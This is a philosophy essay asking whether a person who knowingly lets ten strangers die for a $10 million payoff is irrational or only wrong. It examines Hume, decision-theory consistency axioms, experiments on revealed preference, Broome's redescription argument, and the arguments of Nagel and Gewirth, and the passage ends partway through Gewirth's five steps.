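# Whether taking a large payoff at the cost of other people's lives is irrational or only wrong

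## Two charges against someone who takes the money and lets people die

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone who does something seriously wrong is also irrational. Immanuel Kant and his followers generally hold that immorality is a failure of reason. David Hume's followers hold that someone can be cruel or selfish without making any mistake in reasoning, and Hume wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. In *Immorality and Irrationality*, Alex Worsnip notes that many people consider this one of the deepest questions in moral philosophy, on a level with whether we have free will.

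If the Kantians are right, a person who lets others die for money has made a mistake by standards that apply to her whatever she cares about. If the Humeans are right, we can call her callous and try to stop her, but we can't accuse her of reasoning badly.

### The payoff case

Suppose someone can either take $10 million or prevent the deaths of ten strangers, but not both. She knows all the relevant facts, including that the ten will die if she takes the money. Nobody will ever find out, so she won't be punished or disgraced, and she won't feel guilty. She wants the money for herself. She takes it, and the ten die. Call this the payoff case.

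Without these conditions, it would be too easy to call her irrational. Everyone agrees that immoral acts are sometimes irrational for ordinary reasons. Worsnip gives the example of breaking a promise when you know that the other person will retaliate and wreck something you want, which is foolish for reasons unrelated to its being wrong. Guilt could also make her choice irrational for ordinary reasons, since someone who will lie awake for the next thirty years may have made a bad bargain even by selfish standards. The money has to be for her own use because a person who meant to give $10 million to a hospital might save more than ten lives with it, so it would no longer be clear that she had done wrong.

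Almost everyone agrees that someone who takes the money and lets people die acts wrongly. The dispute is over whether she also reasons badly.

In a harsher variant, she gets the $10 million by pressing a button that kills ten people. Many people think killing is worse than failing to rescue. Anyone who doubts that the original choice is seriously wrong can use this variant instead, since the question about her reasoning is the same in both.

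### Gyges and the mandarin

The case has an early precursor in Plato's *Republic*, where a character named Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd serving the king of Lydia. After an earthquake opens the ground, Gyges climbs down and finds a corpse wearing a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns its setting inwards. He gets himself chosen as a messenger to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and one by an unjust man, and predicts that both would end up stealing and killing as they pleased.

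Glaucon is setting out a common opinion for Socrates to answer. According to that opinion, if a man owned the ring and never used it, onlookers would praise him to one another's faces but privately think him "a most wretched idiot". So the charge of irrationality is first made here against the person who behaves well. Plato's own answer is that injustice damages the unjust person's soul.

French literature has a closer match. Hanotte-Zawiślak, in *Le retour du «paradoxe du mandarin» dans la construction de l'arriviste littéraire*, traces it to the writer Chateaubriand, who asked himself whether he would kill a man in China by a mere wish, and so inherit the man's fortune in Europe, if he could be certain that nobody would ever know. Chateaubriand reported that a voice in his heart cried out against the very idea. In Balzac's novel *Le Père Goriot* the victim has become an old mandarin, a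 Chinese imperial official, and the ambitious student Rastignac puts the question to his friend Bianchon. Bianchon jokes that he is already on his thirty-third mandarin, asks whether this one is very old, and then says no. (Rastignac credits the puzzle to Rousseau. Readers have doubted this since at least 1876, because they can't find the passage in his works.)

Landau (2005), in *To Kill a Mandarin*, turns the story into a thought experiment with explicit conditions. A magician offers you whatever you most want if you inwardly consent, alone in bed at night, to the death of a stranger far away. The stranger has no family or friends and will die painlessly, and nobody will ever connect you with the death. You may ask only for a personal benefit, so you can't ask for an end to world hunger. Landau put the case to audiences on three continents and reports that the vast majority admitted they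 would either kill the stranger or find it very hard to refuse. These were informal shows of hands, and because the two answers are combined, we can't tell how many people would kill the stranger. Landau wanted to know what people would do and took it as obvious what they should do. We can't infer from the strength of the temptation whether giving in to it is irrational.

### Four people who take the money

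People could take the $10 million in quite different states of mind, and it matters a great deal which one we are talking about.

Someone might take the payoff because a convincing forged report has led her to believe that the ten are already safe. This version of the case loses most of its interest. Worsnip uses a stock example in which you eat fish with no way of knowing that it contains salmonella. The salmonella is an excellent reason not to eat the fish, but you aren't irrational for eating it. If she had ignored good evidence that the ten were in danger, she would have been irrational, but her irrationality would be in her belief about the ten, which both sides can accept.

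Another person believes that, all things considered, she ought to save the ten, but she gives in and takes the money. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) gives the everyday example of someone who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that it's time to get back to work on a conference paper. Most philosophers count akrasia as irrational even when the act wrongs nobody, as in this example.

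Another person knows that the ten will die but wrongly thinks that taking the money is permissible, perhaps because she believes that nobody owes anything to strangers. Raskolnikov, the murderer in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, is such a person. As Landau describes him, he thinks that geniuses are above normal morality. Worsnip's "Conscientious Meat-Eater" is a milder case. Ben badly wants to avoid doing wrong and knows that eating meat contributes to the suffering of animals, but he believes that their suffering has no moral weight. Suppose he is mistaken. Eating meat is still consistent with everything else he thinks and wants, but he may be overlooking something that he has no excuse for overlooking.

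The last person, whom I'll call the taker, knows that taking the money is wrong, does not care, and takes it. She is an amoralist, someone who understands moral claims and is unmoved by them. She isn't weak-willed, because she never concludes that she ought, all things considered, to leave the money. She accepts that morality forbids taking it but doesn't see why that should stop her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* says that the amoralist "seemingly" makes moral judgments, because some philosophers doubt that anyone could really judge an act wrong and feel no motivation to avoid it. Readers who share this doubt can suppose instead that the taker knows which acts other people call wrong, and why, and knows that hers is one of them.

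Philosophers disagree only about the taker and the person who thinks the act is permissible. A blameless factual error excuses the person who makes it, and weakness of will is irrational on nearly any view, so neither case shows whether wrongdoing as such is irrational. The taker is the better test of the two disputed cases. When someone has a false moral belief, a critic can always say that the fault lies in how she came to hold it, which makes it a fault in her thinking about what is true. The taker has no false beliefs, so if she is irrational, it must be because of how she responds, or fails to respond, to ten deaths that she fully understands.

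These divisions roughly follow an older classification of wrongdoers by the philosopher Ronald Milo, which Barry summarises in *Wickedness Redux*. Milo's "perverse wickedness" covers people who think their wrong acts are right, and "moral indifference" covers people who know better and feel no remorse or shame. His "preferential wickedness" falls between weakness of will and the taker. It covers people who know that an act is wrong and have some desire to do right, but want something else more. Someone who somewhat wants the ten to live but wants $10 million much more fits that description. She need not be akratic either, since she may never have judged that the ten should come first.

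### What "irrational" can mean

An *end* is something a person wants or aims at for its own sake. Swimming is an end for someone who swims every morning because she loves it, but a means for someone who swims only on a doctor's orders.

A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an action or attitude, whether or not it motivates anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the example of a joke. The fact that the joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason to keep quiet. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, it is a *decisive reason* to keep quiet, one strong enough that you ought to act on it, all things considered. If neither outweighs the other, you have *sufficient reason* either way, enough to make either choice rationally permitted but not required.

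What moves people to act can differ from what counts in favour of their acts. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a corrupt finance minister taxes sugary drinks because her husband's company sells low-sugar ones. The tax will reduce child obesity, and that is a reason for the tax even if she never thinks about obesity. So stipulating that the deaths of ten people don't move the taker leaves open whether those deaths count against what she does. Some philosophers argue that the deaths can't give her a reason to refuse unless they connect with something she already wants, but this doesn't follow from the stipulation alone.

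*Structural rationality* is coherence among a person's beliefs, preferences and intentions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), you intend to shop for groceries today and believe that to do so you must get on your bike now, but you don't intend to get on your bike. These attitudes conflict, and at least one has to change. The conflict is a failure of *instrumental rationality*, the part of structural rationality that consists in taking the means you believe necessary to your ends. An observer can see the conflict without judging whether the groceries are worth the ride.

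*Substantive rationality* is responding correctly to the normative reasons one is in a position to know. When we say that it's irrational to bet your life savings on a horse race, we usually mean that there are strong reasons against the bet and that the gambler could see them, even if the gambler's attitudes are consistent with one another. The salmonella victim isn't irrational in this sense, because only reasons one is in a position to know count. A charge of substantive irrationality is also harder to establish, because the accuser has to defend a view about which facts are reasons and how strong they are.

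Some philosophers deny that substantive rationality is a kind of rationality. John Broome reserves "rational" for coherence, partly because he thinks rationality depends only on what is in a person's mind, whereas a person's reasons can change when the world does. Defenders of the wider use reply that the only reasons that matter to rationality are those that a person's evidence could reveal to her. They can also cite the orthodox view about belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the view that someone who fails to respond to the evidence thereby fails to be rational. Philosophers disagree about how much of this dispute is only about the word "rational". Someone on Broome's side could agree that a person who takes the money ignores a decisive reason, and still not call her irrational.

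### Three claims that people run together

"Moral rationalism" has been a name for so many views that Worsnip resorts to subscripts to keep them apart. Three of them bear on the taker:

1. Morality always gives a reason. If morality requires you to do something, you necessarily have some reason to do it.
2. Morality always gives a decisive reason. If morality requires you to do something, you necessarily ought to do it, all things considered.
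3. Serious wrongdoing is irrational.

The name is best kept for the claim that serious wrongdoing is irrational. Worsnip states the core idea in the principle BEARING, which holds that, non-culpable ignorance aside, "moral considerations necessarily bear on what it is rational to ...". A companion principle, INVOLVEMENT, links wrongdoing to irrationality directly: "Cases of non-culpable ignorance aside, gross immorality necessarily involves irrationality."

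One can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone might grant that the ten deaths give the taker a moral reason to leave the money, but hold that this reason isn't decisive because the $10 million is at least as strong a reason to take it. Someone else might grant that the deaths are decisive but deny that the taker is irrational, because her attitudes are coherent and rationality requires only coherence. The step from "she ought to have saved them" to "she was irrational not to" requires a further premise about what rationality is.

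The exception for ignorance covers only non-culpable ignorance, which comes from misleading evidence or something similar. It does not cover a person who is insensitive to what matters morally, or who reached her moral views by reasoning badly. Worsnip insists on this limit because, if every kind of moral ignorance were an excuse, the view would become the claim that we are irrational only when we fall short of our own moral standards. A person who wrongly thinks she may take the money would then automatically escape the charge of irrationality.

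"Gross immorality" is also a technical term, which Worsnip uses only for cases where the moral considerations against an act outweigh all the non-moral considerations in its favour. This lets Worsnip stay neutral on whether morality always overrides self-interest, but it also means that INVOLVEMENT doesn't settle the payoff case by itself. However wicked the taker seems, her act is grossly immoral in this sense only if ten strangers' lives outweigh $10 million in deciding what she ought to do, all things considered. Someone who thinks the taker has sufficient reason to take the money will deny that they do.

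## Whether consistent preferences rule out the choice

To show that the taker is irrational, and not just callous, a critic could look for a conflict among the taker's own attitudes. This would be the easiest way to win the argument, because the critic would not have to defend a view about how much ten lives matter. Hume thought that no such conflict need exist. Modern decision theory defines consistency far more exactly than he did, but the taker's attitudes need not conflict by that standard either.

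### Hume on unreasonable passions

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Book 2, Part 3, Section 3, Hume calls reason the "slave of the passions", using "passion" for desires and emotions generally. He holds that to be contrary to reason is to be false. A belief can be false because it represents the world and can misrepresent it, but a passion doesn't represent anything. Being angry is a state, like being thirsty or tall, and can't be true or false. Hume concludes that a passion can't be contrary to reason.

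Hume allows that we can loosely call a passion unreasonable in two cases. Someone may fear or want a thing that doesn't exist, like a child who is scared of a monster under the bed. Or someone may misjudge what causes what, and so choose means that won't achieve their end. Both people have a false belief, and Hume insists that even then "'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgement".

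Hume's remark about the scratched finger illustrates this, and he follows it with two examples that people quote less often. He writes that it would be no more contrary to reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, or to prefer what he admits is the lesser good for himself. His argument covers absurd self-sacrifice as well as absurd selfishness, and he isn't recommending either.

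The taker easily passes Hume's test, because she has no false beliefs, either about the deaths or about how to get the money.

One might object that a desire for money is about something, whereas being tall isn't. Humeans can accept this and reply that a belief that doesn't match the world is mistaken, while a desire that doesn't match it is only unsatisfied. A poor woman who wants to be rich hasn't made an error. This argument shows that desires can't be false, but not that falsity is the only fault a desire can have. Hume's opponents think there are other faults. Derek Parfit, for example, argued that some strange preferences are irrational in themselves.

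Hume's view of reason didn't make him a sceptic about morality. Millican notes in *Hume* that Hume, in his later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, called people who deny the reality of moral distinctions "disingenuous disputants". Hume thought we judge people by their characters and approve of characters that are useful or agreeable to their owners or to others, so he could condemn the taker as severely as anyone. But he also discusses a "sensible knave" who behaves well in public and cheats when it is safe, and he concedes that someone with no wish to think of himself as virtuous may be impossible to persuade.

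Some commentators have doubted that Hume meant the scratched-finger passage literally. Annette Baier and others have looked elsewhere in the *Treatise* for ways that reason might limit our ends. Piper, in *Hume's Metaethics*, rejects these charitable readings and holds that Hume meant exactly what he wrote.

### From Hume to decision theory

Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, divides Hume's followers into two groups. Extreme Humeans think that no preference or combination of preferences is irrational. Moderate Humeans agree about single preferences but think that some combinations are irrational. Most people who use decision theory as a guide to rational choice are moderate Humeans. If they are right, a critic can argue that the taker's preferences are irrational in combination, even though no single one is.

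One constraint that moderate Humeans accept is means-end coherence, the instrumental rationality that was missing in the example of the groceries and the bike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from Stephen Darwall. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires a cleaver, yet doesn't intend to use one. Jo is incoherent, and could fix this equally well by abandoning the murder or by deciding to use the cleaver. Darwall's moral is that being incoherent doesn't give a person a reason to carry out the plan. The example also suggests that a coherence requirement does little to restrain a murderer.

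The taker meets this requirement. She wants the money, sees that she must let the ten die to get it, and lets them die. She would violate it if she were determined to get the money, knew that she had to let the ten die, and still couldn't bring herself to intend to let them die.

Sinhababu (2011), in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, states a fuller Humean theory: it is rational to do whatever maximizes the expected satisfaction of one's desires. "Expected" here means weighted by how probable one thinks each outcome is. This theory can find people irrational even when they have no false beliefs. Sinhababu discusses Christine Korsgaard's example of Howard, a man in his thirties who will die before he is fifty or so unless he has a course of injections now. He agrees that a long life is the greater good, but injections horrify him and he refuses. Sinhababu distinguishes the settled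 strength of a desire from the force it has at the moment of action, which a vivid image can magnify. Howard's settled desire to live is stronger than his settled aversion to needles, but the needles are close and easy to imagine, and old age isn't. So he fails by the standard of his own desires. (Hume's remark about choosing one's own lesser good suggests that Hume himself would have let Howard off.)

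Someone could take the $10 million the way Howard refuses the needle. Suppose a man cares more about ten lives than about any sum of money, but grabs the cash because it is stacked in front of him and the ten people are only a number to him. Sinhababu's theory implies that he is irrational, but it gives no grounds for calling the taker irrational, because her settled desires and her momentary desires agree.

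### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the standard account of consistent preference in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in the 1940s. The account has four axioms for preferences over prospects, which are either definite outcomes or lotteries with known probabilities.

1. Completeness. Given any two prospects, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
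2. Transitivity. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
3. Continuity. If she ranks A above B and B above C, then there is some lottery between A and C that she ranks exactly level with B.
4. Independence. If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a lottery that gives her A or C to a lottery that gives her B or C, provided the chance of C is the same in both.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences satisfy all four conditions, we can assign a number to each outcome, called its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

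The converse matters more for the taker and is easier to prove. If someone ranks prospects by expected utility, her preferences meet all four conditions, whatever utilities she assigns. They are complete because, of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal. They are transitive because "larger than" is transitive. They are continuous because, in a mixture of the best and worst of three prospects, raising the chance of the best from zero to one raises expected utility continuously from the lowest value to the highest, passing through the middle one. They satisfy independence because mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others scales both expected utilities by the same factor and adds the same amount to each, which leaves their order unchanged. None of these steps depends on what the outcomes are.

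### Two people who satisfy every axiom

Suppose the taker's utility is her gain in millions of dollars, minus 0.1 for each death. A second person values money the same way but subtracts 50 for each death. For both, refusing an offer has a utility of zero, because they gain nothing and nobody dies. Each receives three offers of $10 million, on different terms.

| What the $10 million costs | The taker (0.1 per death) | The second person (50 per death) |
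|---|---|---|
| Ten certain deaths | 10 − 1 = 9, accepts | 10 − 500 = −490, refuses |
| A 10% chance of 500 deaths | 10 − 5 = 5, accepts | 10 − 2,500 = −2,490, refuses |
| 500 certain deaths | 10 − 50 = −40, refuses | 10 − 25,000 = −24,990, refuses |

In the middle row, a 10% chance of 500 deaths counts as 50 expected deaths.

The taker considers how many people will die and how likely their deaths are, and she refuses when the payoff is too small for the expected number of deaths. For $10 million she will let 99 people die but not 101. She treats a stranger's life as worth $100,000, while the second person treats it as worth $50 million. Both satisfy every axiom, because both rank prospects by expected utility. Someone who gave strangers' lives no weight, and so refused nothing, would also satisfy the axioms, as would someone who gave them negative weight and would pay to have strangers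 killed.

The example leaves out the taker's knowledge that taking the money is wrong, but including it need not change her choice. Suppose she dislikes doing wrong and subtracts 2 whenever she does it. The payoff then scores 7, and she still accepts. If she doesn't care about doing wrong, as in the original case, she subtracts nothing. Kantians look for the contradiction elsewhere, in what she must accept simply because she is an agent with ends of her own, and a list of her preferences wouldn't reveal that sort of contradiction.

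Someone who won't accept any chance of a stranger's death, however small, for any amount of money has more trouble satisfying the axioms than the taker does. She prefers getting $10 million with no deaths to getting nothing, and getting nothing to a death. Continuity requires her to rank some gamble between the $10 million and the death equal to getting nothing, but she ranks every such gamble lower, even if the chance of death is one in a billion. (The second person in the table doesn't have this problem, since she would take $10 million at a 10% risk of one death, which scores 5.) We might conclude that the person who refuses any risk is irrational, or that rationality doesn't really require continuity, but neither conclusion counts against the taker.

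### A taker whose preferences run in a circle

Some callous people do have inconsistent preferences. Suppose another taker is offered two deals. In the one-death deal, she gets $1 million and one stranger dies. In the two-death deal, she gets $2 million and two strangers die. She prefers the one-death deal to no deal, because a million dollars is a lot of money. She prefers the two-death deal to the one-death deal, because once she has accepted one death, she thinks she may as well take the second million. But she prefers no deal to the two-death deal, because when she compares those two, two deaths seem too terrible to accept.

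These preferences violate transitivity, and a dealer could exploit them with what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose the deals are contracts that take effect at midnight, so nobody dies while she is trading. She starts with no deal. The dealer offers her the one-death deal for $1,000, and she agrees because she prefers it to no deal by more than that. The dealer then offers to replace it with the two-death deal for another $1,000, and she agrees again. Finally, she pays the dealer a third $1,000 to cancel the contract. She again has no deal, but is $3,000 poorer.

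The series of trades may not prove her irrational. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used to like such arguments and now likes them less. Real dealers of this kind are rare, and someone who sees the whole series coming could pick one deal in advance and stick to it. Carlsmith thinks there are better arguments for transitivity. In one, a person prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. She is offered a choice between two coin tosses, one for apples or pears and the other for oranges or grapes. The first looks better to her because apples beat oranges and pears beat grapes. The second also looks better because grapes beat apples and oranges beat pears. She can't choose both, and this conflict arises without a dealer.

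Suppose the circular taker must change. Any of three changes would make her preferences consistent. She could become more callous by dropping her scruple about the two-death deal. At 0.1 per death, the one-death deal scores 0.9 and the two-death deal scores 1.8, so she takes the second. She could become somewhat less callous and stop at one death. For instance, if she weighs the first death at 0.5 and the second at 3, the deals score 0.5 and −1.5. Or she could weigh each death at 50 and refuse both deals. As Carlsmith remarks, an incoherent agent could become many different coherent agents. Each of them would like the extra money, so the prospect of getting it can't settle which one to become.

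The pump also makes her lose money for the wrong reason, since she ends up $3,000 poorer with both strangers alive. If she responds by becoming more callous, she keeps the $3,000, but two people die.

### How selfish and generous people do on consistency tests

All of this shows only that someone could take the payoff and have consistent preferences. In practice, people who care little about others may tend to be inconsistent, or generous people may. Economists have mostly worried that generous people are. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) set out to answer colleagues who were tempted to call unselfish behaviour in experiments irrational.

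They recruited 176 students from economics courses and had each of them divide tokens with another, anonymous student. A token was worth between one and four points, depending on who got it, and each point was worth ten cents. On one budget, for example, the student had 40 tokens, worth three points each if she kept them and one point each if she passed them on. On another these values were reversed, so each point she gave up gave the other student three. Most students faced eight budgets and the last group faced eleven. The experimenters then picked one decision at random and paid the students according to it.

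GARP, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, is a test for contradictions between such choices. If a student picks one split when she could have had another, she shows she likes the first at least as much. She contradicts herself if, on a different budget, she picks the second split when she could have had the first with something left over. The test also catches contradictions that run through a chain of choices. If her choices pass, some well-behaved utility function over her own money and the other person's could have produced all of them.

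Only 18 of the 176 students violated GARP or one of two related axioms, and three did so seriously. For comparison, Andreoni and Miller simulated people who choose at random. Of these simulated people, 78% violated the axioms when given eight budgets and 95% when given eleven.

The consistent students wanted very different things. Forty of them, or 23%, kept every token on every budget. Twenty-five always gave themselves and the other student equal payoffs. Eleven gave the tokens to whichever of the two would get more points from them. The rest fell in between. In an extra task for the last group of students, 23% showed something like jealousy and would give up some of their own payment to reduce the other person's. Their choices could also fit a stable set of preferences.

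The result for the selfish students shows little, because somebody who keeps everything every time can't fail the test. Andreoni and Miller acknowledge that all-or-nothing choices reveal little about consistency. They therefore ran a second simulation that drew at random from the students' actual choices, and 76% to 86% of the simulated choosers failed. So the students in the middle, who traded their own money against someone else's, were following a pattern. No lives were at stake in the experiment, and students in the first four sessions went home with an average of $9.60.

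Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, ran a similar test with lives in place of money. They asked 1,745 American adults to imagine a war that country A is certain to win. A can fight on conventionally, and millions of conscripted soldiers will die, or it can bomb civilians in country B to force an early surrender. Each civilian it kills saves more than one soldier. Participants chose the combination of civilian and soldier deaths that felt morally right to them in each of 21 scenarios with different numbers. They then repeated all 21 with the story changed so that either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

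Between 71% and 78% of participants never violated GARP, depending on the version of the story, while people answering at random would make a median of 61 violations. In the version where neither side was willing, 14% of participants never sacrificed a civilian, 17% always chose the fewest total deaths, and 64% compromised at least once. The first two groups held opposite views about killing civilians and were both consistent, though again their rules made violations impossible. Those who compromised could easily have violated GARP, but 59% of them never did.

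Participants also changed how much they valued each group when the story changed. Guzmán and colleagues estimate that, on a scale where 0.5 means equal concern, the average participant gave civilians a weight of 0.61 when neither group was willing and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. Most people stayed consistent within each version, which is good evidence that people can be consistent while trading off lives at quite different rates. This bears less directly on the payoff case, because the participants gained nothing from anyone's death and were reporting what felt right rather than what they would do.

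People who care about lives can also be inconsistent. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. But when the same options are described as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance that nobody dies, most people prefer the gamble. On the usual interpretation they have contradicted themselves, but nobody would infer that they are worse people than the taker, whose preferences are consistent.

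### Broome's argument that consistency alone is empty

On the moderate Humean position, rationality forbids circular preferences but permits the taker's. Broome argued in the early 1990s that this position is unstable, because the consistency axioms have no content unless we first say that certain preferences are irrational in themselves.

His argument starts from people who seem to violate transitivity for good reasons. Mamou gives an example from Amartya Sen. A host offers you one of two pieces of fruit and will eat the other herself. You would take a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but between the two apples you would politely take the small one. These preferences form a circle, but they aren't foolish. The natural defence is that taking the large apple and leaving your host a small one is a different outcome from taking it and leaving her an orange, so your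 preferences aren't really circular.

Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Cities bore Maurice and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. If staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice count as different outcomes, his preferences are transitive.

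However, anyone with circular preferences can make them consistent by distinguishing outcomes more finely. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes Herb, an investor who cares only about returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. If Herb treats "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes, his preferences are no longer circular.

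The circular taker can use the same trick. She can claim that refusing the one-death deal is squeamish and refusing the two-death deal is decent, so "no deal" was always two outcomes. Her ranking is then transitive. From best to worst, it is refusing the two-death deal, the two-death deal, the one-death deal, and refusing the one-death deal. She can also say that the $3,000 bought her the satisfaction of having refused the two-death deal.

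If every such redescription is legitimate, no pattern of choices violates transitivity. Broome concludes that redescription must be limited in one of two ways. Either we may treat two outcomes as different only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, or we may distinguish them as finely as we like but are rationally required to be indifferent when there is no such difference. Both versions imply that certain preferences are irrational however well they fit with a person's other preferences, which a Humean denies. Broome therefore argues that a moderate Humean must either adopt the extreme Humean view that no pattern of choices is irrational or stop being a Humean.

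James Dreier replied on the Humeans' behalf that Maurice's own concerns can supply the limit. On his view, Maurice's preferences are in order if he cares about how staying at home relates to the trip he turned down. If he hadn't noticed the circle, or noticed it and didn't care about the difference, he is irrational. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would rank staying at home when Rome was the only alternative above mountaineering, a comparison he could never face in practice. Mamou objects that this can be the wrong comparison to test. A woman called Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for her the relation that matters is between Rome and home, because being in Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. Her choices make sense, although she needn't pass Dreier's test.

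Mamou defends decision theory by arguing that it starts from a description of the choice and assumes that this description already includes everything the person cares about. Maurice may say that cowardice matters to him or that it doesn't, but not both, and once he has settled on a description, the axioms do constrain him. On this view, Broome criticises the theory for not doing something it was never meant to do. Mamou concedes that we need another theory to determine which descriptions are acceptable, and that an anti-Humean might still win the argument at that stage.

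Filipović thinks all three proposals fail. Against Broome, Filipović imagines that Maurice stays at home, watches a documentary about mountains, and feels silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To know whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome, we need to know whether it changes how good the outcome is, and to know that, we need to know whether Maurice may rationally treat it as a difference. Filipović would rather give up the assumption that transitivity binds everyone in every kind of choice.

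The Humean reply seems good enough for the people in these stories. We can usually tell whether someone cares about a distinction or has invented it to escape criticism. Herb has plainly invented his, since by hypothesis he cares only about returns. Someone who sincerely cared about every such distinction would escape the criticism, but a Humean can accept that, because such a person would be extremely fussy rather than confused.

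Even if Broome is right, his argument doesn't apply to the taker in the payoff case. Her preferences are transitive under the plainest description of her options, so she has no inconsistency to explain away, and adding the names, ages and families of the ten doesn't change that. Broome's limit also rules out a preference only when the two options don't differ in any way that matters. Whether ten people live or die matters enormously, so his limit allows her to prefer either outcome. To use it against her, a critic would have to add that it is irrational to prefer the worse of two outcomes, and that $10 million for her with ten people dead is the worse one.

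## Arguments that wrongdoers contradict themselves

The taker has consistent preferences, and she also thinks that some things are worth having and that she has reasons to get them. Presumably she also thinks it matters whether she lives or dies. Thomas Nagel, Alan Gewirth, Christine Korsgaard and Julia Markovits have each argued that anyone who thinks such things about herself is committed to thinking that other people matter too. If any of them is right, the taker contradicts herself when she takes the money, and a critic can show this from premises she accepts.

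All four have to get from the taker to the ten strangers, and most of the trouble comes there.

### From "my life" to "a life"

Suppose the taker were one of the ten. She would think there was a reason to save her, and Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), asked whose reason it was. A reason is *agent-relative* if a full statement of it has to refer back to the person whose reason it is, as in "it would save her own life", and *agent-neutral* otherwise, as in "it would save a life". Anybody who can help has the agent-neutral reason. Nagel called the two kinds "subjective" and "objective", and Piper, in *Nagel's Internalism*, summarises his thesis as the view that anything of genuine value gives everyone a reason to promote it, for other people as well as for themselves.

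Applied to the taker, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. She accepts that she has a reason to stay alive.
2. She is one person among others who are equally real. So whatever she judges about herself as "I", she must be able to judge about herself as "someone", with nothing left out.
3. Judging that there is a reason to do something includes accepting a justification for doing it, and this can move a person to act.
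4. So when she judges that there is a reason for someone to stay alive, without knowing whether that someone is her, the judgement must still be able to move her.
5. If it can move her before she knows who the person is, the reason is agent-neutral. The deaths of the ten therefore give her a reason to leave the money.

Nagel thought that a person who accepts the first step and rejects the last is a practical solipsist. Unlike an ordinary solipsist, she believes that other people exist, but when she decides what to do, she can't see herself as one person among them. A judgement about "someone" doesn't move her until she learns that she is that person. As Piper explains Nagel's reasoning, the impersonal judgement already contained the justification, so if that judgement couldn't move her, the justification can't be what moves her now.

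The argument depends on step 4, which a consistent egoist can reject. She holds that each person has a reason to preserve her own life and get what she wants. She applies this principle to everybody, and agrees that each of the ten has an excellent reason to hope that she refuses the money. She can also view herself from the outside and judge that the woman with the offer has a reason to accept. That judgement motivates her only when she adds that she is the woman, because the principle gives people reasons to look after themselves.

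Ordinary beliefs work in a similar way. The philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess, until he realised that the sack was in his own trolley. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack ought to do something about it, but he saw to his own sack only once he knew he was that shopper, and this doesn't make him a solipsist. A defender of Nagel might answer that Perry was already moved to some extent, since he was trying to find the shopper and help. That's true, but an egoist wouldn't have bothered to look, and Nagel needed to show that the egoist is making a mistake.

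*The Solipsism of Self-Interest* (2026), an essay in a student journal, tries to repair Nagel's argument so that it avoids Nicholas Sturgeon's objections. It argues that once we accept that other people exist and have their own sense of being a self, the fact that one of these selves is mine adds no information that could generate a reason. The taker could agree that this fact adds nothing to a complete description of the world and still think it matters. Similarly, the fact that it is now five to three adds nothing to a railway timetable, but it may give someone a reason to run for the three o'clock train.

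According to *Practical objectivity, freedom and a realistic autonomy*, a chapter in a study of Nagel's philosophy, he was already revising his view of reasons in his preface to the book, and in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) he accepted that some reasons are agent-relative.

His argument does work against a common sort of wrongdoer, though. In *The Sources of Normativity*, her 1992 lectures, Korsgaard imagines asking a stranger who is tormenting her, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The stranger would resent it as well as dislike it, and resentment involves thinking that the other person has a reason to stop. If the taker would be outraged at someone who let her die for $10 million, she thinks that her death gives other people a reason, and she needs to explain why the ten deaths don't give her one. But in the victims' place she might beg, bribe and threaten without being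 outraged or thinking that anybody owed her anything.

### From needing something to having a right to it

Gewirth's argument, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), starts from the fact that the taker acts. Anyone who acts has a purpose that she regards as good, at least in the sense of being worth achieving. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* points out that this is true even of a burglar. Whatever her purpose is, she needs freedom and well-being to achieve it. Freedom is control over what she does through her own informed and unforced choice. Well-being includes life and health, protection against losses such as theft, and things that expand what she can do, such as education and wealth.

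From there the argument has five steps, which the taker is supposed to go through in her own voice:

1. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods, since I can't achieve my purposes without them.
2. So I must have freedom and well-being.
3. So other people should not interfere with my having them.
4. So I have a right to them.
5. I claim this right simply because I am an agent with purposes, so every agent has the same right.

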